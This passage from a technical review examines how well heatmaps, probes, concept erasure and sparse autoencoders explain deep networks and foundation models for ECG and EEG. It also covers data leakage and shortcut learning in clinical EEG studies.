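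### Why a textbook heatmap is weak evidence

Before these tests, researchers often took a heatmap that matched medical knowledge as a sign that the network had learned medicine. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* concludes from GradCAM maps that its network analyses ECGs much as cardiologists do.

In *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) made a more careful case that an existing network, trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs, had learned features similar to textbook criteria. They applied integrated gradients to the network, with a flat line as the baseline, and averaged the heatmaps for people with atrial fibrillation, people with left bundle branch block and healthy people, using 200 ECGs from each group. They got similar results on a second database.

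Part of this evidence now looks weaker. When Bender and colleagues applied integrated gradients, the R peaks had the highest relevance for atrial fibrillation. The QRS complex has much the same shape with and without atrial fibrillation, so they assumed that the network was using the irregular spacing of the peaks. They may be right, but integrated gradients had the strongest correlation with signal height of all 13 methods in Gumpfer's comparison, so it would probably have marked the R peaks whatever the network was using. The heatmaps also differed between the versions of LRP that Bender and colleagues tried. Some concentrated on the R peaks, while another marked artifacts and the waves between the peaks.

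The finding about P waves is more convincing. The P wave disappears in atrial fibrillation, and in healthy ECGs it had strongly negative relevance, meaning it counted against the diagnosis. The P wave is small, so a bias towards tall parts of the signal can't have produced this result.

The same caution applies to newer work. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* reports that 61.4% of importance fell on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P wave and 14.2% on the T wave, and describes this as consistent with clinical expectations. A method that only followed the voltage would also favour the QRS complex. The study also includes a better test. Removing the 20% of the signal with the highest importance reduced the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% when the removed portion was chosen at random.

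### Deleting what a heatmap marks

Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they use the network's own predictions. Arends and colleagues took the 1% of data points that scored highest on a heatmap, replaced them with values interpolated from their neighbours plus some noise, and ran the network again. They repeated this until they had replaced 30% of the data. With SmoothGrad heatmaps, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level. It fell to about 0.65 with the gradient, gradient × input and DeepLiftSHAP, and to about 0.75 with most other methods. With GradCAM it was still 0.92, so the network still predicted well without the points that GradCAM had scored highest.

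SmoothGrad came first in the deletion test, although its heatmaps stayed partly the same when the network was randomised. These results can occur together if a heatmap always marks the steepest parts of an ECG. Such a heatmap will stay partly the same after randomisation, and deleting the parts it marks will worsen the predictions of most ECG networks. So a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is specific to the network it is supposed to explain.

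Deletion tests can also mislead because an ECG with patches of interpolated noise is unlike anything the network saw in training. The network's predictions may then fail because the signal is unfamiliar, regardless of what information was deleted. Gumpfer and colleagues left out deletion tests for this reason. Comparing heatmap-guided deletion with random deletion only partly solves this problem, since damage to a QRS complex makes the signal more unusual than damage to a flat stretch.

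*EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) tested six attribution methods on five EEG foundation models by replacing one channel at a time with its average value and measuring the drop in the network's score. It then compared the ranking of channels by this drop with the ranking from each method. For CBraMod, on recordings from healthy people in a depression dataset, the rank correlation was 0.98 for integrated gradients and −0.34 for GradCAM. For EEGMamba, on the same task, it was 0.53 for integrated gradients and 0.91 for occlusion. Occlusion had some advantage because it masks parts of the signal, as the test does. For LaBraM and BIOT, most correlations on normal and abnormal EEGs were too weak to be statistically significant.

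The best results, though impressive, are averages over about 100 correctly classified recordings and concern a ranking of whole channels, so they don't validate a heatmap of one patient's EEG. The best method in these tests also depended on the network, so a user would have to repeat the tests for each new network.

### Agreement between methods and between networks

Arends and colleagues also compared the methods with one another. Closely related methods gave similar results. For example, GradientSHAP and a smoothed form of integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.96. Correlations between different families of methods were uniformly low, as one would expect of methods that calculate different quantities.

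Heatmaps from networks that were identical except for their random starting weights showed only moderate agreement. For most methods, the average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and guided backpropagation, had the lowest, at 0.29, and SmoothGrad had the highest, at 0.82. Even for normal rhythm, one of the simplest labels, the average over all methods was 0.57.

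Heatmaps from a single network are a poor guide to new disease markers when heatmaps from equally accurate networks agree poorly. Low agreement doesn't prove that the explanation method is unfaithful, since equally accurate networks can differ internally.

Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, accept this study's conclusions but note that it used data from one centre and one type of network. Some of the instability might therefore be specific to that setting.

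Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, found more agreement when they looked only at whole EEG channels. They trained a convolutional network to tell 70 people with depression from 70 healthy people, and it was 91% accurate on people not in its training data. They then used five methods to rank the 19 channels by importance. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of channel pairs that two methods ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders. Integrated gradients and GradCAM had a tau of 0.93, so they agreed on about 96% of pairs. DeepSHAP had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, so it agreed with each of them on about 70% of pairs.

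The agreement of 0.93 is less independent than it seems, because GradCAM can't rank electrodes precisely and Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with gradient × input, which is closely related to integrated gradients. They also tried to identify which moments in the recordings mattered, but the results were too unstable to interpret. In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) found similar instability in intensive-care data. Heatmaps for predictions five minutes apart differed sharply while the patient remained in circulatory failure, although the study examined only two patients.

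### One network, two explanations

A heatmap that highlights moments in a signal doesn't show which frequencies influenced the prediction. To get a heatmap over frequencies from the same network, one can add an inverse Fourier transform, which turns a spectrum back into a signal, before the first layer. The combined network takes a spectrum as its input, so any attribution method can score the frequencies.

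In *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025) showed that a heatmap over time and a heatmap over frequencies can highlight different features. They trained networks on artificial signals in which either a short waveform or a dominant frequency revealed the class, then tested the networks on signals that contained both. In one example, DeepLift's heatmap over time marked only the short waveform, and its heatmap over frequencies marked only the dominant frequency. Either heatmap alone would have missed a feature the network was using.

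To detect such cases, they borrowed the uncertainty principle from signal processing. A signal that is confined to a few moments must contain many frequencies, and one that contains few frequencies must last a long time. If a signal of N samples has nearly all its energy in Nₜ moments and N_f frequencies, then

Nₜ × N_f ≥ N × (1 − (εₜ + ε_f))²

where εₜ and ε_f measure how much lies outside those moments and frequencies. Suppose a heatmap over 1,000 samples is concentrated in 20 moments and its counterpart in 5 frequencies, with both ε values at 0.1. The product is 100, but a single feature would need at least 640. The two heatmaps must therefore be marking different features.

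Such violations were common in some forecasting tasks. Excluding LIME, which produces sparse heatmaps by design, they occurred for up to 95% of electricity demand samples. For networks that told adults from newborns by their ECG, the highest rate was 10%, and most rates were at or near 0. A violation proves that two heatmaps differ, but heatmaps can also differ without one, so the other ECG heatmaps didn't necessarily match. In one of the adult-and-newborn datasets, the heatmap over time highlighted a brief irregularity, while the heatmap over frequencies highlighted the average level of the signal. The two groups' average levels differed considerably, and a heatmap over time alone would not have shown that the network used this difference.

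To test how a network uses the familiar EEG frequency bands, Ma and Wang filtered one band out of one channel and used the filtered recording as the baseline for integrated gradients. Because integrated gradients satisfies completeness, the attribution scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs with and without that band. This total shows how much the output depends on, for example, alpha activity at the back of the head, and it can also be found by running the network on both recordings. The filtered recording may still differ from the recordings the network was trained on in ways that affect its output.

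### Uses that remain

None of these tests justifies showing a doctor one patient's heatmap as proof that the prediction was based on the ST segment. For the networks that Gumpfer and colleagues tested, whether the heatmap highlighted the ST segment depended largely on the explanation method. Heatmaps are also unreliable evidence of what a disease does to the body, because even one that accurately shows what the network used can highlight a suppressor variable.

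Arends and colleagues advise treating heatmaps as exploratory tools and checking them separately for each task. Finding faults is a good exploratory use, because a heatmap only has to suggest where to look. In several ECGs where the Brazilian network missed atrial fibrillation, the heatmap's relevance was concentrated on noise or a drifting baseline. An engineer can clean such a recording, rerun the network and see whether the diagnosis changes.

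Averaged channel rankings can also be useful once a masking test has confirmed them for the particular network. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal suggest using them to choose a smaller set of electrodes for a wearable device that detects loss of balance. Retraining the network with only those electrodes would test this choice directly.

Heatmaps can also suggest experiments on the network. Arends and colleagues propose a scale of explanations from 0 to 5 and place heatmaps at level 1, because a heatmap that marks the T wave doesn't show whether the network used the wave's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval, which ends with the T wave. Level 2 requires showing how a change to the ECG alters the prediction. For the P-wave finding, that would mean erasing only the P waves from healthy ECGs and checking whether the network's score for atrial fibrillation rises.

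## Looking for known physiology inside trained networks

To find out what a network measures, not just which parts of a recording it uses, researchers can examine the numbers its layers compute. They check whether those numbers contain a familiar quantity, such as alpha power, and whether the predictions get worse when they remove it. This works fairly well for features that already have names. It has also produced candidates for new features, but confirming them requires evidence from outside the network.

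### Reading a known feature from internal activity

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a known quantity from a network's internal activity. Suppose one layer describes an EEG epoch with 200 numbers, h, and the epoch's alpha power is z. A linear probe predicts

ẑ = w · h + b

The researcher computes z with the ordinary formula and chooses w and b to keep the squared errors small, usually with a penalty on large weights. The network itself stays fixed. The probe's score on new recordings is

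R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of z. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) audits three EEG foundation models, CSBrain, CBraMod and LaBraM, on five tasks: detecting depression, stress and seizures, classifying seizures by type, and staging sleep. The researchers used probes to try to predict 63 engineered features from each model's activity, including band powers, measures of irregularity and measures of synchrony between electrodes. The probes succeeded in 847 of the 945 combinations of feature, model and task (89.6%).

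The threshold for counting a feature as encoded was low. A probe had to explain at least 4% of the feature's variation, outperform probes trained on shuffled values and on noise, and pass two smaller checks. Spectral features far exceeded the 4% minimum, with typical R² values between 0.7 and 0.85, but the evidence for many other features is weaker.

Even a high R² is limited evidence that the network learned anything about physiology during training. Band power accounts for much of the difference between EEG epochs, and random filters would preserve some of it. The shuffled values and the noise only rule out a probe that fits chance patterns. A better comparison would be the same network with random weights.

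The way foundation models learn may also favour some features over others. Many train by reconstructing hidden parts of a recording. *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models* argues that this suits EEG badly, because the brain's rhythms have little power compared with non-rhythmic background activity. A model can reduce its reconstruction error most by reconstructing the background accurately.

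*EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) also probes EEG foundation models for physiological features, and *Interpreting Deep Learning Features for Myoelectric Control* compares learned and handcrafted EMG features. But a successful probe can't show that a network relies on a feature, since the network may, for example, encode alpha power in every layer without using it.

### Erasing a feature to see whether the network needs it

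Concept erasure tests more directly whether a network relies on a feature. The researcher removes from one layer's activity everything a linear probe could use to predict the feature, then runs the remaining layers unchanged. If accuracy falls, the network probably needed something that was removed.

The EEG audit did this by first calculating the covariance of each of the layer's 200 numbers with the feature. These covariances form a direction, which becomes u when scaled to length 1. The erased activity is

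h′ = h − ((h − μ) · u) u

where μ is the average activity. None of the 200 numbers then correlates with the feature in the training data, so a linear probe fails. Most of the features consist of several values, such as the mean and the maximum over electrodes, and for these the audit removed several directions at once.

In 648 of the 945 combinations (68.6%), accuracy fell more than chance would explain and more than when the researchers removed random directions, so they judged these features to be causally used. Another 199 were encoded but not detectably used.

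This probably overstates how many features the models use, because erasing one feature also removes part of any feature that correlates with it. Suppose a layer has only two numbers, alpha power α and theta power θ. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.6, and the network's prediction depends only on theta. Erasing alpha turns the theta number into

θ′ = 0.74θ − 0.44α

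After erasure, the theta number has a correlation of only 0.8 with its original value. The predictions get worse, which makes it look as if the network had used alpha. A better erasure formula would not help, because a probe can predict alpha from the theta number as long as the two are correlated. Complete erasure therefore has to remove whatever they share.

EEG features overlap heavily. The 63 features in the audit consist of 328 values, but each layer has only 200 numbers. If each erasure removes one direction per value, the directions can't all be independent. For LaBraM on seizure detection, all 63 features counted as used. Grouping features with correlations above 0.8 and counting only the strongest in each group barely changed the totals for each family of features. This corrects for counting near-duplicates, but each erasure still removed more than its own feature.

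Some erasures seem to have disabled the model altogether. On seizure types, erasing relative gamma power reduced LaBraM's macro-F1 from 0.700 to 0.171. Erasing each of five other features, including the variability of delta waves and the coupling between theta and gamma, caused exactly the same drop, probably because the damaged model gave the same answer for almost every recording.

The audit's erasure formula is a simplified version of LEACE, a method that changes the activity as little as possible. The simplified version can change it more, and the researchers present their results as evidence about this version only. They also estimated chance variation by resampling single epochs, which treats epochs from the same person as independent and makes small drops look more certain than they are. Linear erasure can also miss a feature that the network stores in a nonlinear form, so some features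 judged unused may matter.

### How much of the performance known features can match

The audit's last step was to train a logistic regression on the features judged to be used and see how close it came to the foundation model. The researchers expressed the result as a closure ratio:

closure = (score with used features − score with noise) / (score of foundation model − score with noise)

The noise score comes from a logistic regression trained on random numbers. For CBraMod on stress, closure is (0.723 − 0.530) / (0.884 − 0.530), or 0.55. Closure averaged 0.793 over all models and tasks, which the researchers describe as recovering 79.3% of the foundation models' advantage over the noise baseline. The table gives averages over the three models. The scores are macro-F1 for sleep stages and seizure types and AUROC for the rest.

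| Task | Noise | Five band powers | Used features | Foundation models | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.505 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| Sleep stages | 0.187 | 0.661 | 0.748 | 0.783 | 0.94 |
| Seizure or none | 0.501 | 0.881 | 0.840 | 0.921 | 0.81 |
| Seizure type | 0.299 | 0.693 | 0.615 | 0.799 | 0.66 |
| Stress | 0.509 | 0.686 | 0.687 | 0.826 | 0.56 |

The "advantage" is measured against guessing, so any good pipeline recovers much of it. A logistic regression on just the five band powers has an AUROC of 0.981 for depression, which would give a closure of about 0.98 without any analysis of a network. On both seizure tasks, the band powers did better than the longer list of features selected by erasure. The longer list clearly helped only in sleep staging.

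So a closure of 0.99 means that known features are enough to detect depression in this dataset. It doesn't show that the foundation models use those features, since two models can have the same AUROC and rely on different information. A stricter test would check whether the logistic regression and the network make the same prediction for each recording.

The low closure on stress is more interesting for finding new features, because the foundation models used something in the signal that the logistic regression didn't. This could be a feature nobody has named, or a combination of the 63 features that a weighted sum can't express, such as high theta power that matters only when alpha power is low. Training boosted trees on the same 63 features would help separate these explanations. The gap itself is uncertain, though, because the test set for stress has only 192 EEG segments.

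### Splitting mixed activity into separate features

Probes look for one known feature at a time. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to split all of a layer's activity into separate features, including ones nobody thought to look for. This is meant to undo superposition, in which single units respond to several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the task as finding a dictionary of directions from which a few entries at a time are enough to rebuild each pattern of activity. A common version computes

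z = TopK(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

Each column of D is one dictionary feature, and z contains each feature's strength. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c so that the rebuilt activity ĥ is close to the original h.

In the earlier example of superposition, two units stored three events: a blink, an epileptic spike and chewing. A spike produced the activity (−0.50, 0.87), which is hard to interpret from either unit alone. An autoencoder with one dictionary feature per event and k = 1 would rewrite it as (0, 1, 0), which indicates a spike and nothing else. But the autoencoder's loss rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features. Like the network's own loss, it has no term for physiology, so a person still has to work out what each feature means.

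*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to CSFM, an ECG foundation model. CSFM cuts each channel of a standard 12-channel ECG into 0.1-second pieces and describes each piece with 768 numbers. The autoencoder learned from about nine million pieces and describes each one using 8,192 features, of which 128 are active on average.

To find out what the features respond to, the researchers took each feature's highest value in an ECG and measured how well it separated ECGs with a given diagnosis from those without. Across 16 diagnoses, the best single feature averaged an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the network's own 768 dimensions. Some features respond to patterns that are easy to recognise on the trace. One is active on premature ventricular beats but not on the normal beats around them. Another, for atrial fibrillation, is active on the quivering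 baseline between QRS complexes. Both kinds of feature also appeared in ECGs from PTB-XL, a dataset not used to train the autoencoder.

The researchers also tested written descriptions of the features. A language model described each feature from the ECG pieces that activated it most, then used only that description to predict how active the feature would be on other pieces. Over 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65. This is a much better check than asking whether a description sounds plausible. However, the researchers drew the 1,000 features from the 2,991 that had passed filters for interpretability, and those 2,991 made up only a little over a third of the dictionary.

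The comparison between 0.88 and 0.78 is not quite fair, because one figure is the best of 8,192 candidates and the other the best of 768. A second comparison has a similar problem. Duan and colleagues trained probes on all the features together, and the average AUROC for the diagnoses was 0.946 with dictionary features and 0.929 with the network's own dimensions. But the first probe had more than ten times as many inputs, and it received each feature's maximum over the ECG, while the second received averages. If a premature beat activates a feature at strength 1 in two of 100 pieces, the maximum is 1 and the average is 0.02. The researchers chose the maximum because averaging dilutes brief events. The improvement may therefore have little to do with sparsity.

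They also tried removing features. For each of four targets, they trained a linear predictor on the network's activity, found the dictionary feature that contributed most to its score and turned that feature off in 80 ECGs. The score for left bundle branch block fell by 0.62, while turning off a random feature or one for atrial fibrillation had no effect. Removing the largest contributor to a linear predictor has to lower its score, so the drop is weaker causal evidence than it may seem. The experiment confirms that single features can contribute a lot to a prediction made from the network's activity. It does not test whether CSFM's own later computations depend on those features, since they came from its last layer.

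### Training the autoencoder again

If a dictionary describes the network, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find much the same features. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) tested this with 450 autoencoders for six frozen ECG foundation models, using five depths, five dictionary sizes and three random starting points. For each pair of starting points, they took up to 256 of the most active features from each dictionary and paired them to match as closely as possible. The table gives the results on MIMIC-IV-ECG, the hospital collection that also supplied the ECGs for CADENCE.

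| Foundation model | Rebuilding (R²) | Features never active | Match between single features | Overlap of the spaces they span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 0.955 | 10% | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.958 | 17% | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| ST-MEM | 0.960 | 21% | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.985 | 45% | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.990 | 55% | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| CSFM | 0.979 | 38% | 0.29 | 0.78 |

Individual features match poorly, scoring 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 would mean that two features point in the same direction. The spaces spanned by the two sets of features overlap much more, at 0.70 to 0.78.

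These results are compatible because different features can span the same space. An autoencoder's features can mix signals just as a network's own units can, although the autoencoder was meant to prevent this. For example, if one autoencoder finds alpha power and theta power and another finds their sum and difference, each feature in one pair has a match of only 0.71 with its closest counterpart in the other.

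CSFM, the model that Duan and colleagues analyzed, has the lowest match of the six. The two studies trained their autoencoders differently, so the figure may not apply exactly to the CADENCE dictionary. Still, a biologist who finds an interesting feature in such a dictionary should train several more dictionaries and check that the feature reappears. It is safer to say that a layer's activity contains information about QRS duration than that the network has a unit for it.

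Duan and Qiu also accounted more carefully for unequal numbers of candidates. For each of 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration, they picked the best feature on training data and tested it on other patients. The average correlation was only about 0.26 to 0.32 on MIMIC-IV-ECG, although heart rate and QRS duration had much higher correlations than most measurements on PTB-XL. Trained dictionaries beat random ones of the same size by 0.03 to 0.09 on PTB-XL. Training therefore helps, but with average correlations near 0.3, a large set of random directions would probably achieve most of that correlation.

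### Testing the names given to features

Researchers often name a dictionary feature after whatever changes its activity. For example, they may call a feature an alpha feature if filtering out alpha waves changes its activity. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, found a serious weakness in this reasoning. They removed either the 8–12 Hz band or the equally wide 30–34 Hz band from EEG recordings and measured how much the activity of the dictionary features changed. They tested 27 combinations of three models (two EEG foundation models and one image model), three datasets and three depths.

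Removing alpha had a larger effect in every combination, by a factor of 7.33 on average. But alpha waves are also much stronger than activity at 30–34 Hz, so removing them changes the recording more. The researchers therefore mixed each filtered recording with the original,

x(λ) = (1 − λ)x + λ × x_filtered

and chose λ so that both edits changed the recording by the same amount. The factor fell to 1.42, and it was above 1 in 19 of the 27 combinations. For the image model it averaged 1.02, so that model had no real preference for alpha.

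Even the smaller factor depends on what counts as an equal edit. When Cao and colleagues divided the original effects by the amount of spectral energy removed, the factor was 0.28, which would mean that the features were less sensitive to alpha. The test sets also had only two, four and 15 people. In unedited recordings, the features that had responded most selectively to alpha tracked alpha power only weakly. Their correlations with alpha power were mostly negative and averaged 0.14 in absolute value, against 0.10 for comparison features.

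The erasure audit has the same weakness. Its random directions matched the number of values in a feature, but not the amount of activity removed. Directions that correlate with band power probably carry more of a layer's activity than random ones, so removing them would do more damage even if the network did not use band power.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) used a different control. They trained autoencoders on three EEG models adapted to separate normal from abnormal recordings, with data from 3,036 people. Then they took the dictionary features most closely related to one property, such as abnormality, and set them to their average values in the opposite group. They measured the effect with two probes, one for the property they wanted to remove and one for a property they wanted to keep. A selective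 change should make the first probe fail while leaving the second largely unaffected, and it should do so better than changing features in random order.

In the later layers of the model SleepFM, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues could remove information about abnormality while largely preserving information about age, and vice versa. In REVE, another model, they found no such selectivity for abnormality, although probes could detect abnormality well. In some other layers, changing the features for age or psychiatric medication damaged everything, an effect they call a "wrecking ball". They treat such entanglement as a fault in the model that could hide bias. The entanglement may also come from the patients, since a property more common among older people correlates with age in any dataset, so removing one removes part of the other, as with alpha and theta.

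To translate the changes back into physiology, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the EEG spectrum from the models' activity. As they moved an abnormal recording towards normal, its delta and theta power fell and its alpha peak returned. Part of this was inevitable, because changing all the features to their normal averages would produce an average normal spectrum. The reconstruction recovered amplitudes well, with R² values of 0.77 to 0.82, but not phase, so the method can't yet show the shape of an epileptic spike or a delay between two channels. The researchers attribute the missing phase to how the models were pretrained, though they add that a more powerful decoder might do better.

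### From known features to new ones

Every test so far depends on what people already know. A probe needs a quantity to predict, and a dictionary feature gets its name by comparison with existing labels. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues say their own method "verifies rather than discovers". Verification has some value for a biologist, because if a network trained without engineered features encodes alpha power and QRS duration, those quantities are at least a natural way to describe the signal. Finding something new requires a picture of what the network learned that doesn't start from existing knowledge.

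Such pictures depend heavily on the network. In *What does my network learn?* (2025), Göktepe-Kavis, Aellen and colleagues trained two convolutional networks to tell from the EEG which of three images a person was looking at. EEGNet, designed for EEG, was right 52% of the time, and ResNet, designed for photographs, was right 53% of the time; chance was 33%. Heatmaps for both networks highlighted the first 0.3 seconds after the image appeared, when the brain's visual response is strongest. But EEGNet's heatmaps were strongest at the back of the head, over the visual areas, while ResNet's also included frontal or central electrodes, depending on the heatmap method. A researcher's conclusions about where the brain distinguishes the images could therefore have been quite different depending on which network they used.

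Göktepe-Kavis and colleagues prefer EEGNet's heatmaps because they resemble the average EEG response more closely. With GradCAM applied to the first layer, each person's highest correlation averaged 0.72 for EEGNet and 0.63 for ResNet. A heatmap scores higher on this criterion if it copies the signal, which also made some ECG heatmaps look better than they were. The researchers acknowledge that a network would score lower if it had found something absent from the average response.

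The most promising candidate for a new feature comes from the University of Freiburg. *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG* (2025) describes a network that can run backwards. Its layers split their input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and compute

y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂)

y₂ = x₂

The network can be run backwards because subtracting f(y₂) from y₁ recovers x₁ exactly, however complicated f is. The researchers trained it to separate normal from pathological EEGs in the Temple collection, where it reached 85.5% accuracy. They then started from the centre of each class in the last layer and ran the network backwards to get a typical EEG for that class. As specialists would expect, the typical healthy EEG had a stronger alpha rhythm at the back of the head, and when the researchers generated signals for one electrode at a time, the pathological ones had large slow waves at the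 temples.

The researchers also trained a small network to imitate the large one. It compares the EEG with 64 one-second waveforms, each tied to a pattern of electrodes, and adds up the similarities with fixed weights, so a person can inspect every part. Its predictions matched the large network's in 88.8% of cases, which leaves about a ninth of the large network's decisions unexplained. A closure ratio doesn't measure this kind of agreement. The small network's accuracy on the real labels was 82.6%.

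The typical healthy and pathological EEGs differed unexpectedly below 0.5 Hz, which is slower than the delta band as clinicians use it in practice. Their average voltages were different at the two forehead electrodes. The researchers removed everything above 0.5 Hz from the recordings and trained the network again, and it still reached 75.4% accuracy. A much simpler statistical model did equally well with only three numbers per electrode, which describe the average voltage and the 0.5 Hz wave in each two-second window. A direct comparison of the recordings then confirmed that these slow signals were stronger at the forehead in healthy people.

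At that point the learned feature had become an engineered one, which any laboratory can compute without the network. It is still unclear what the feature means. The researchers suggest that patients may move their eyes less. Each eye acts like a small battery, so its movements shift the voltage at the forehead. Recording eye movements separately would test this explanation. If the difference disappears when patients are compared with healthy people who move their eyes equally often, the feature is a sign of illness in the eye muscles or in alertness, not a new brain rhythm. If the difference remains, the next step would be to look for it at other hospitals, using equipment that doesn't filter out such slow signals.

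## Data leakage and shortcuts that learned features can hide

A network can score well on its test recordings for reasons unrelated to the disease. Data leakage means that information about the test set reaches the model during training, for example because the same people appear in both the training and test sets. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the disease, such as a trace of the recording device. Pipelines with hand-engineered features can have both problems too, but their listed features limit what they can pick up. To find such a fault in a network, someone has to think of it and design a test for it.

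### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how much leakage can inflate a network's accuracy. They took five-minute EEGs from 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia and 49 people who complained of memory problems but had no detectable impairment, and cut each recording into about 150 two-second segments. If researchers test on a random tenth of all segments, about 15 of each person's segments go into the test set and 135 into the training set, all with the same label. Even if the researchers had assigned the diagnoses by tossing a coin, a network could label the test segments correctly by recognising the person. Its accuracy could then approach 100% on the test set but would be 50% on new people.

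Brookshire and colleagues used a published convolutional network without changing it. Its accuracy was 99.8% when they split segments at random, but 53.0% when they kept all of each person's segments on one side of the split. The confidence interval for the lower figure, 43.1% to 64.8%, includes chance. The Alzheimer's patients were ten years older on average than the other participants, so the network had apparently not even learned to exploit age.

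They also trained a second network to detect seizures in recordings from 14 epilepsy patients. Its accuracy fell less, from 79.1% to 65.1%. Every patient contributed segments with and without seizures, so recognising the patient did not reveal the label. But the network could still learn what a particular patient's seizures look like, or be trained on one part of a seizure and tested on another.

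The researchers then checked 63 published studies that applied deep learning to EEGs of people with brain disorders. Only 17 clearly kept all of each person's data on one side of the split. Another 39 split by segment or did not mention separating people, three used both kinds of split, and four were unclear. The search was not exhaustive, and some of the 39 may have split correctly but described it badly. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (2025), which compared more than 100,000 trained models, also recommends splitting by person, except for applications such as brain-computer interfaces that may only need to work for one person.

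Segments can come from the same trial as well as the same person. In *Automating Learner Assessment*, Nanayakkara and Halloluwa (2026) tried to use the EEGs of 23 people to predict how familiar they were with faces and equations. A convolutional network had an F1 of 0.985 when neighbouring segments could be divided between the training and test sets, but 0.604 when each trial's segments stayed together.

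A leak inside the training data can also mislead researchers before the final test. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) reports very high accuracy on validation samples from people the model had already seen, but chance accuracy on new people. Researchers often use validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so a leak there can lead them to choose the wrong model.

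### Engineered features leak too

*Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (Geethapriya and Pattabiraman, 2026) compared both kinds of model on EEGs from 121 children, 61 of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The table gives some of the accuracies.

| Model | Input | Random segments | New children | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 95 band powers | 90.0% | 65.6% | 24.4 |
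| Random forest | 95 band powers | 86.3% | 65.1% | 21.2 |
| Logistic regression | 95 band powers | 73.8% | 59.9% | 13.9 |
| Convolutional network | Voltages | 75.2% | 72.7% | 2.5 |

The results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that hand-engineered spectral features are highly vulnerable to leakage, whereas convolutional networks generalise to new people. The logistic regression and the support vector machine received the same features, but the support vector machine lost almost twice as much, so the classifier's flexibility also matters. The convolutional network stopped training when it no longer improved on children set aside for validation, which may have kept it from memorising the others. Brookshire's network for Alzheimer's disease trained for a fixed 70 passes over the data without such a check and lost 47 points. On new children, the support vector machine and the convolutional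 network both had an AUROC of 0.72.

*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) reports an even larger drop with engineered features on the same children's recordings. A random forest with 252 features per segment had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% with a random split and 61.0% on new children. In 149 adults with and without Parkinson's disease, the figures were 92.0% and 56.2%. Neighbouring segments overlapped by half, so a random split often put the same second of EEG in both the training and test sets.

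Opacity costs little here, because a subject-wise split exposes this kind of leakage without anyone having to look inside the model.

### Shortcuts that survive a subject-wise split

*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (Lin, Wu and Jung, 2026) examined a stress dataset with 70 recordings from only 17 people, 14 of whom had the same label in all their recordings. An earlier evaluation had let the same people appear in both the training and test sets, and a foundation model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on its best split. When Lin and colleagues used a subject-wise split, three foundation models and five traditional methods scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

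Lin and colleagues argue that even a good subject-wise score would have been ambiguous. In a group this small, stressed people might happen to have thicker skulls, and a network that had learned to detect skull thickness would also do well on new people from the group. To see how strongly the foundation models encode a person's identity, they measured how much of the variation in the learned features was between people. Across three models and four datasets, this share was 13 to 89 times what random numbers would give, and it rose in every case when they trained the models further on the labels.

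In two of the three models, part of this identity signal came from the non-rhythmic background of the EEG. Removing the background from the recordings made a probe 9 to 19 points worse at identifying people. When the researchers instead erased identity from the learned features, the labels became 6 to 12 points easier to predict in the two main datasets where each person had recordings of both classes. They therefore recommend recording each person in both states where possible, as it is for mental arithmetic but not for Alzheimer's disease.

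Shortcuts can also come from the experiment. Emotion datasets often label an EEG by the video the person was watching. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) points out that a network can learn to recognise the response to each video and then output that video's label. Testing on new videos would remove this shortcut, but a subject-wise split doesn't, because the test subjects watch the same videos as the training subjects.

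### Negative controls for foundation models

Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, tested whether the apparent advantages of foundation models have more ordinary explanations. The study kept five pretrained networks fixed and trained simple classifiers on their features. The main stress test used 1,187 recordings from a hospital in Seoul, of people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The best classifier for each set of features had the following AUROC, averaged over the three classes:

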